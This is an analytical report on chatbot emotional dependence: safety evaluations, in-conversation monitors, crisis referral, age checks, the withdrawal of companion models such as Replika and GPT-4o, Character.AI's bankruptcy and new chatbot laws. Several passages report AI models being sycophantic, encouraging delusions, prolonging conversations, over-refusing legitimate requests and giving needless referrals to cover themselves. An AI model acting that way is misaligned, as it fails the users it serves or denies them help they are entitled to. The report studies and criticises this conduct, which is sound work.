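| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% | 91.3% | 99.9% |

Between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of messages that broke the emotional-reliance policy rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI says the rise was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model online. But OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of conversations, so readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect a real increase.

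A score that counts messages can also make conversations look safer than they are. If violations fell at random, a model that complies in 96.3% of its messages would break the policy at least once in 53% of conversations with 20 replies (1 − 0.963²⁰). At 99.5% compliance, the figure would be about 10%. Violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations, which would lower both figures. A company could give the actual figure by publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation.

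OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tests. Two smaller models that OpenAI added later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no significant change from their predecessors.

OpenAI builds these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests demanding, but it also favours new models over old ones. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of conversations that the old model failed, the old model will score close to zero and the new one about 90%. A fair comparison needs some conversations chosen without regard to how any particular model handled them.

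Anthropic tests a model by having a Claude model play out a worrying scenario with it over dozens of exchanges. Another model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. Anthropic's 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions (lower is better). But Opus 4.5 rarely corrected course when it continued older conversations that might already have been sycophantic. Apparently, a model that avoids starting a bad pattern can still be poor at ending one. Developers should test for both, especially if the app's memory will carry old conversations over to a new model.

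### Where simulated users mislead

A language model playing a distressed person tends to write clearly and answer the question it has been asked, whereas real users mistype, change the subject, and return after days of silence with an unrelated question. Developers have trained most models to be agreeable, so a simulated user may accept good advice much more readily than a lonely person would. A tester can check how realistic the simulated conversations are by mixing them with real ones that users have agreed to share and asking clinicians to tell them apart.

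OpenAI's simulated users err in the other direction because they are deliberately adversarial, and the company warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI distinguishes such worst-case tests, in its account of GPT-5.1, from online measurements, which track how often problems occur in real use and can detect changes in user behaviour. Neither method can replace the other; for example, a model could pass every worst-case test and still become a nightly habit for people whose conversations never look alarming.

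The passage of time is the hardest thing to simulate. A test can compress six weeks of conversation into ten minutes, but a simulated user can't actually lose sleep or lose touch with friends. Such tests therefore measure how a chatbot behaves towards someone who appears dependent, but not whether it makes anyone dependent.

### Instructions and training

OpenAI's largest published improvement came in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5 to handle sensitive conversations. OpenAI reported that compliance with its policy on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, and on mental health from 27.3% to 92.6%. These figures come from automated grading of difficult cases, so the selection problem may also apply to them. By the same automated score, non-compliant replies on mental health fell by about 90%. OpenAI also had human experts rate replies to difficult mental health conversations, and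 they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models, so the results don't contradict each other, but the experts' figure is a reason not to assume that users would notice a 90% improvement.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, sets out principles that more detailed policies turn into rules. Under these policies, according to the GPT-6 Astra card, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users known or predicted to be under 18, it should also refuse romantic role-play and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need more support, it should encourage contact with parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people.

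Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and to accept the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard suits Ines better than a fixed rule would, because she might well endorse twenty minutes of comfort a night but not losing her Sunday calls. It is also harder to test, because a grader can spot a reply such as "I'm all you need" but can't see what Ines would endorse on reflection. Askell and Carlsmith accept that judgement makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

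A reply may also comply with a policy on emotional reliance and still prolong the conversation. Platformer points out that the sample reply OpenAI published to illustrate its approach to emotional reliance ends by inviting the user to keep talking. Compliance scores measure only the replies, so a developer who wants to know whether such training reduces dependence has to track users over several weeks.

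### Checks during the conversation

Once a model has been trained and released, a real-time check can monitor its conversations. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested such a check on 30 invented dialogues. A parasocial relationship developed in ten, the chatbot was merely sycophantic in another ten, and the remaining ten were neutral. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 assessed five times whether the conversation so far showed a parasocial relationship.

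| Answers needed to block the conversation | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues wrongly blocked | Neutral dialogues wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Zero false alarms in 20 dialogues is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Claude also wrote the dialogues, so the evaluator was tested only on parasocial relationships as its own model family depicts them. Asking the evaluator five times reduces random errors but not errors it makes every time. The method used about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users.

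The bigger problem is that the check looks for signs of a parasocial bond, which is often harmless. In one dialogue, the user's first message triggered it by calling the chatbot the only source they trusted now. That message deserves a careful reply, but the system would respond by blocking the conversation or rephrasing the reply, and the paper didn't test how either would affect the user.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower check for rare, serious danger. It uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. The notes let ChatGPT recognise that a harmless-looking question follows a disclosure in another chat, but they don't cover emotional reliance. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses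 improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats.

### Breaks, referral and set topics

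OpenAI encourages teenagers to take a break after using ChatGPT for a long time, and some laws now require reminders. Reminders are inexpensive and treat everyone alike, but a reminder based only on time can't distinguish a student revising for an exam from one who is afraid to log off. Ines's twenty minutes a night would never trigger one. Reminders may be most useful for giving people who already want to stop an easy moment to do so, provided the chatbot doesn't then plead with them to stay or hint that they should. A company can test this by showing reminders to a random half of its users.

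Referral means directing users to people who can help. On Claude.ai, a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and triggers a banner with local helplines. ThroughLine, which supplies the helplines, covers more than 170 countries. Common Sense Media argues that conversations about mental health should lead to a rapid handoff to human care. That is right in an emergency, but many of the adults whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get such care. The tests by Brewster and by Common Sense Media recorded whether chatbots referred people to help, but didn't measure whether anyone would have called.

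In 2025, OpenAI described a more forceful kind of referral. If its systems detected someone planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could contact the police about an imminent threat. The company did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

A company can also confine the model to set topics. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, from 2024, found that models given only a system prompt still answered questions unrelated to their task, and that training them to reject such questions worked better. Models have since become much better at following a developer's instructions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. This suggests that a one-line restriction in the homework app's prompt would now work, although the tests didn't measure topic confinement.

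The harder problem is deciding where the topic ends. A student who tells an algebra chatbot "I can't do question 4 because my parents are shouting" is talking about both algebra and home. A chatbot that only discusses algebra will ignore the problem at home, and will do so more reliably the better it follows this restriction. Restricting a chatbot to one topic works best from the first day, before anyone relies on it for something else.

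### How corrections go wrong

Developers can raise a chatbot's safety scores by making it cold. OpenAI's score counts policy violations, so a chatbot that answered every sad message with only a helpline number might score well. OpenAI similarly says that GPT-6 Luna's higher scores for resisting harmful requests may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate ones. Every safety score therefore needs to be paired with a usefulness score, preferably from users who weren't in danger.

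Needless referral is a subtler failure because each instance looks responsible. Askell and Carlsmith worry that if Claude is trained always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might generalise into a model that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a hypothesis about training, but needless referral could also affect users directly. Someone who mentions a bad day and gets a crisis line will probably say less next time. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. That figure counts only refusals, so a developer would need to count separately the helpful answers that include an unnecessary helpline.

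The most damaging error may be to break off support at the moment of disclosure. Suppose Tomas spends an hour working up to saying, for the first time to anyone, that he sometimes wants to hurt himself, and a filter ends the conversation by replacing the chatbot's reply with a notice that it can't discuss this topic. In another study that Science News describes, licensed psychologists reviewed simulated therapy chats and counted rejecting an already lonely person among five kinds of unethical behaviour. A test will miss this failure if it stops at the first safe reply, so the simulated user should keep writing for at least ten more messages after any disclosure.

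### A graduated response for Tomas

Suppose the homework company decides to support pupils in distress instead of shutting them out. It first tries a single rule, which is to give a helpline number and return to schoolwork if a pupil mentions distress. It then tries distinguishing three levels of concern.

| Level | What Tomas does | What the chatbot does | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Says once, after a bad quiz, that home is awful and he feels stupid | Responds kindly, asks what happened and lets him choose between talking and algebra | A helpline or a lecture about AI |
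| Rising | Writes every night for three weeks, stops mentioning friends and says nobody else understands him | Tells him that it is worried he is facing this alone, asks who else knows and offers to help him write to his aunt | Agreeing that nobody else understands, or refusing to talk |
| Danger | Says he is thinking of hurting himself | Asks whether he is in danger now, gives a crisis number, urges him to wake an adult and keeps responding while he does | Ending the chat or changing the subject |

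At the rising level, the chatbot also stops ending its replies with questions that merely prolong the chat. At the danger level, the app alerts a trained person, under rules that Tomas and his parents heard about when he signed up. A single message can change the chatbot's reply, but the app involves a person without Tomas asking only if there is immediate danger or several different signs. The level can also fall. If Tomas tells his aunt and starts seeing friends, the chatbot shouldn't treat every later sad message as a crisis.

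To see whether any of this helps, the company writes 20 profiles for each level and runs each one ten times on the original app and on both corrected versions. Clinicians check a sample of the scores. The figures below are invented, but they show a pattern worth looking for:

| Result | Original app | Single rule | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: gives a needless referral | 2% | 34% | 6% |
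| Rising: encourages contact with other people | 21% | 45% | 79% |
| Danger: gives crisis help at once | 64% | 97% | 96% |
| Danger: breaks off or changes the subject after the disclosure | 9% | 41% | 5% |

A company that measured only crisis help would have released the single rule, which scores 97% on that measure. The other rows show that, under this rule, the chatbot also sends a third of mildly unhappy pupils to a helpline and abandons four in ten of those in danger.

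The company shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small differences. Ten runs of one profile tend to be similar, so 200 conversations may provide little more information than the 20 profiles behind them. The margin of error on the 79% would be about 6 points if all 200 conversations were independent, but about 18 points if there were effectively only 20.

The company should then repeat the test with new profiles, written by someone who hasn't seen the corrections, and have a different developer's model play the pupils. Otherwise it may only have taught the app to handle these 60 invented teenagers. If the results are similar, the next step is a trial with real pupils. The simulated Tomas rings his aunt because his profile says he will, so the simulation can't show whether the chatbot's suggestion would lead a real pupil to call someone. In the trial, a random half of pupils would get the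 new version, and a trained person would be on call for both groups. After six weeks, the company can ask pupils in each group how they are sleeping and whether they have told anyone what is troubling them.

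## Restricting or withdrawing a chatbot that people depend on

A company may restrict or withdraw a chatbot when correcting its replies isn't enough. It may find that the chatbot is unsuitable for a whole age group, that a popular feature does harm, or that it can no longer afford to run the service. Any restriction or closure will affect people who already rely on the chatbot, including those whose reliance led the company to act.

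### Age limits

An age limit works only if the company knows which users are children. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, describes three ways to find out. With *attestation*, users state their age, usually by entering a date of birth. With *estimation*, software infers it, for example from how they behave on the platform. With *verification*, users prove their age, for instance by uploading a driving licence. Attestation collects the least data, but a fifteen-year-old can easily enter a false date. Verification is harder to fool, but it requires adults to provide an identity document before they can talk to the chatbot about private matters such as a divorce or a drinking problem.

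A company can combine the methods by estimating everyone's age and asking for proof only from people who seem young. Suppose a companion app has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its software detects 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It will miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags will be adults. Any real system makes both kinds of error, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one increases the other. Adults who write like teenagers or write about school, such as nineteen-year-old Ines, will probably have to prove their age more often.

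Character.AI went further than most companies when it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. Nobody appears to have published a study of how these teenagers fared, so we don't know how many turned to friends, moved to another chatbot, or entered a false birth year to keep chatting.

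A year later, state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts in the company's data, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). A company can therefore still hold a large amount of data about children it no longer serves. The count doesn't show that the ban failed, because the stored accounts may have been idle since it began.

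### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

The best-documented withdrawal of a companion feature began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe what followed. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators of a Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later the company let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version.

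Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down with little notice at the end of September 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users and found reactions ranging from indifference to grief like that of losing a loved one. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another app.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a general-purpose assistant. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that they had lost a tool or a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share was still hundreds of thousands of people.

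Moving a companion to another model may not help. One user quoted in a study of the protests said of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A company can give users a copy of their chats, but a different model will continue them differently.

### Measuring grief after an update

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies of how people react to such changes. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined that their Replika and other things they used or loved no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be no more disappointed at losing their Replika than a favourite app, so the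 mourning scores seem to reflect more than annoyance at losing a useful product.

In the third study, the researchers examined real reactions by collecting 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and using language models to classify the posts' tone and emotion.

| Measure | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
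| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The negative share of posts did not rise around the same date in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor updates in general explain the change. The researchers also read 100 of the posts classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether. But the people posting in February may not have been the same as those posting in January, since angry users had a reason to start posting and contented users may have had nothing to add.

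The last two studies were experiments, but the updates were imagined. In one, 320 users of companion apps read that their companion would either behave as before or turn cold and reject them. Some also read that they could return to the original. Without that option, the mourning score was 51 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. The option reduced the score for the cold companion to 39, so most of the effect remained. It also raised the score for the unchanged companion to 16, perhaps because offering a way back made people suspect a hidden change.

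In the other experiment, 302 users read about improvements to a companion. The mourning score was 14 for no change, 21 for better language skills, and 40 for a new ability to love hundreds of other users at once. An update that a developer's engineers consider an improvement can therefore upset users.

A later paper by De Freitas and colleagues compared the Replika change with the arrival of GPT-5. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the paper covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. In the earlier study, Replika's daily average was also about 38% after the update but about 25% before it, so the size of the increase depends on how the researchers counted. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and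 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health.

OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came without warning. We can't attribute the smaller rise after GPT-5 to that notice, though, because most people don't use ChatGPT as a partner. Nobody clinically assessed the people who posted, and people who post about a chatbot are likely to be more attached to it than most users. The studies provide good evidence that some users grieve after such changes, but they don't estimate how many do or for how long.

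### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8–9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company linked to support resources and told users that the service was still running, that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Replika's users got less than this in 2023, but for seven weeks nobody could say whether Character.AI users' companions would survive.

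On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, backed by an investment fund. Its bid for the app is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, or about three months of the losses. Disney separately bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. As of 5 December the sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

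The sale creates a privacy problem for users who are attached to their companions. They can keep them only if the buyer gets their old chats, which may contain things they have never told anyone else. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale and want the buyer to keep the company's original privacy promises. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, had asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged appointing one but did not require it. A week later, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

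The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) replies that this is not a sale to a data buyer, and that chats will be transferred only so that people can keep using their accounts. It adds that no accounts belonging to users under 18 will be transferred. The company can keep that promise only for users it knows are under 18. If the 2.1 million known minors were 90% of the real total, about 230,000 more children would be treated as adults and have their chats transferred.

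### Whether to continue or stop

If a company keeps a compelling chatbot running, more people may come to depend on it, and those who already do may depend on it more. Aalto University's account of interviews with AI companion users describes emotional reliance that can deepen gradually, as in human relationships. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about stopping grew over four weeks, and grew faster with warmer models. So delaying a withdrawal may make it harder for more people. But withdrawing the chatbot immediately harms the people who are already most attached, and they may have the fewest alternatives.

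The dilemma is less severe if the company treats new and existing users differently. It can close the feature to new users immediately, which prevents new dependence, and give existing users longer. Replika ended up with roughly this arrangement, but only after cutting everyone off. Existing users stay exposed to whatever made the company act, which seems acceptable if the worry is that some people spend too many evenings with a companion chatbot. But if the chatbot encourages suicide or engages in sexual role-play with children, the company should stop that behaviour for everyone the same day and help people with the consequences.

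Some people will also be better off when a chatbot is withdrawn. A user who has tried for months to quit may be relieved when the app closes, and the studies of grief would mostly miss this relief because they looked for signs of loss. A company that assumes every attached user needs its chatbot could justify never withdrawing it.

### A careful withdrawal

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) observes that no platform has designed a deliberate ending for these relationships. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, the paper's recommendations include advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", readable copies of chats and a review of the psychological impact before a major update. The recommendations are based mainly on public Reddit posts in English, and nobody has yet tested the proposed designs with users.

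If the sunset mode makes the companion gradually more distant, users may feel the same rejection that produced the highest mourning score in the experiments. It may be better to keep the character as it was and reduce the time available, as Character.AI did with teenagers, though no study has compared the two approaches.

A companion app that is closing might proceed like this:

| Stage | What the company does | Why |
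|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Stops new sign-ups and long subscriptions, and sets aside enough money to run the app until its last day | Nobody new becomes attached, and a cash shortage doesn't decide the date |
| Announcement | Gives a firm date at least several weeks away, the reason, and what will happen to the chats, in its own voice | Users can plan, and don't take a business decision for a rejection |
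| Final weeks | Leaves the character unchanged, turns off messages that draw people back, and offers chat exports and contact with trained people | People can prepare without becoming more attached |
| Last day | Lets users say goodbye, and prevents pleas, hints and promises to return | A plea would hurt most when nobody can stay |
| Afterwards | Deletes the chats unless a user has asked to move them, keeps human support open, and surveys willing users after one and three months | Grief may outlast the app, and the next company needs better evidence |

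A company has to set the money aside in advance, because once bankrupt it must consider its creditors as well as its users. Replika sold lifetime subscriptions for about $300 when De Freitas and colleagues studied it. A company that sells such subscriptions while planning to close also misleads its most committed users.

The same steps apply when a company withdraws a single model or feature. For a general-purpose assistant, the company should first find out who uses the old model for emotional support, because a notice written for programmers won't help those users. It can let users return to the old model while it fixes an unpopular update, but it should say how long that option will last, or they may go through the loss twice.

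### What the law requires

New York and California passed the first two American laws on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Most of California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims.

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the core of the definition is that the system provides "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to fit this definition. Before the bill passed, the lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned that it might cover even ordinary website assistants. The final law excludes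 chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as some game characters and smart speakers. A general-purpose assistant that people also confide in is probably still covered, because it is not used *only* for those purposes. However, JCOTS notes that some analysts think the exemptions may excuse mainstream providers.

New York's definition depends more on design. In a Mondaq commentary's paraphrase, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. On the commentary's reading, this includes chatbots that merely act as companions. But the law excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general-purpose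 assistant has a better argument for exemption in New York than in California. Tomas's homework app, which is warm and remembers him, could plausibly count as a companion chatbot in California but not in New York.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | To anyone who could reasonably be misled, and always to known minors | To every user at the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
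| Break reminders | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicidal content, refer users to crisis services and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to keep it from known minors | None |
| Reporting | Every year from 1 July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals | None |
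| Enforcement | People injured by a violation can sue | The attorney general |

These duties address emergencies and deception more than dependence, and neither law specifies how a company should withdraw a chatbot. The yearly count of crisis referrals will include unnecessary ones.

Other states followed quickly. JCOTS counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. States including Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modelled proposals on SB 243. Most proposals require regular disclosures, crisis protocols, reports and extra protection for minors. They also ban chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals and leave enforcement to the attorney general. Some go further than SB 243 by restricting manipulative features and unpredictable rewards for minors.

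Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House, would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human, suggest a break after three hours and offer crisis resources. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. The SAFE BOTs Act would block state laws on the matters it covers. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating companion chatbots since September 2025. The White House has discouraged states from regulating AI. According to Nelson Mullins, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court but exempted child safety protections. That exemption is one reason so many states concentrated on minors.

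China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like chatbots in December 2025. The draft would require providers to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, to step in when someone shows signs of dependence, and to have a person take over if a user speaks explicitly of suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Providers would also have to let users leave easily and give notice before taking a service offline.

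### Speech, privacy and access to support

In the United States, the main constitutional objection is that these laws restrict speech. Users may have a right to listen even if a chatbot has no right to speak, and JCOTS notes that courts have upheld that right for contentious material. The objection is strongest against laws that would stop adults from having romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot, and weaker against rules that a company must disclose what its product is or have a plan for emergencies. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content, but the two overlap. For example, a rule against pleading with users who want to leave regulates both a design feature and what a chatbot may say.

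Privacy advocates object that protecting children can mean collecting more data about everyone. Age verification ties an identity document to an account, and crisis detection involves scanning private conversations. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes the objection more concrete, because data a company collects for safety may later belong to someone else. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring companies to delete evidence of age after checking it, and by barring the sale of chats without each user's consent.

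Restrictions can also take away support that people can't easily replace. In a 2026 survey that JCOTS cites, 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed people who used a chatbot because they couldn't get a therapist. Some Replika users said that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. A teenager whose parents are hostile or violent may be unable to ask them for the consent that some rules require. This doesn't show that an unrestricted companion is the right support for such a teenager. But if a legislature closes one source of help without funding another, it should at least require companies to report what happened to the people who lost it.
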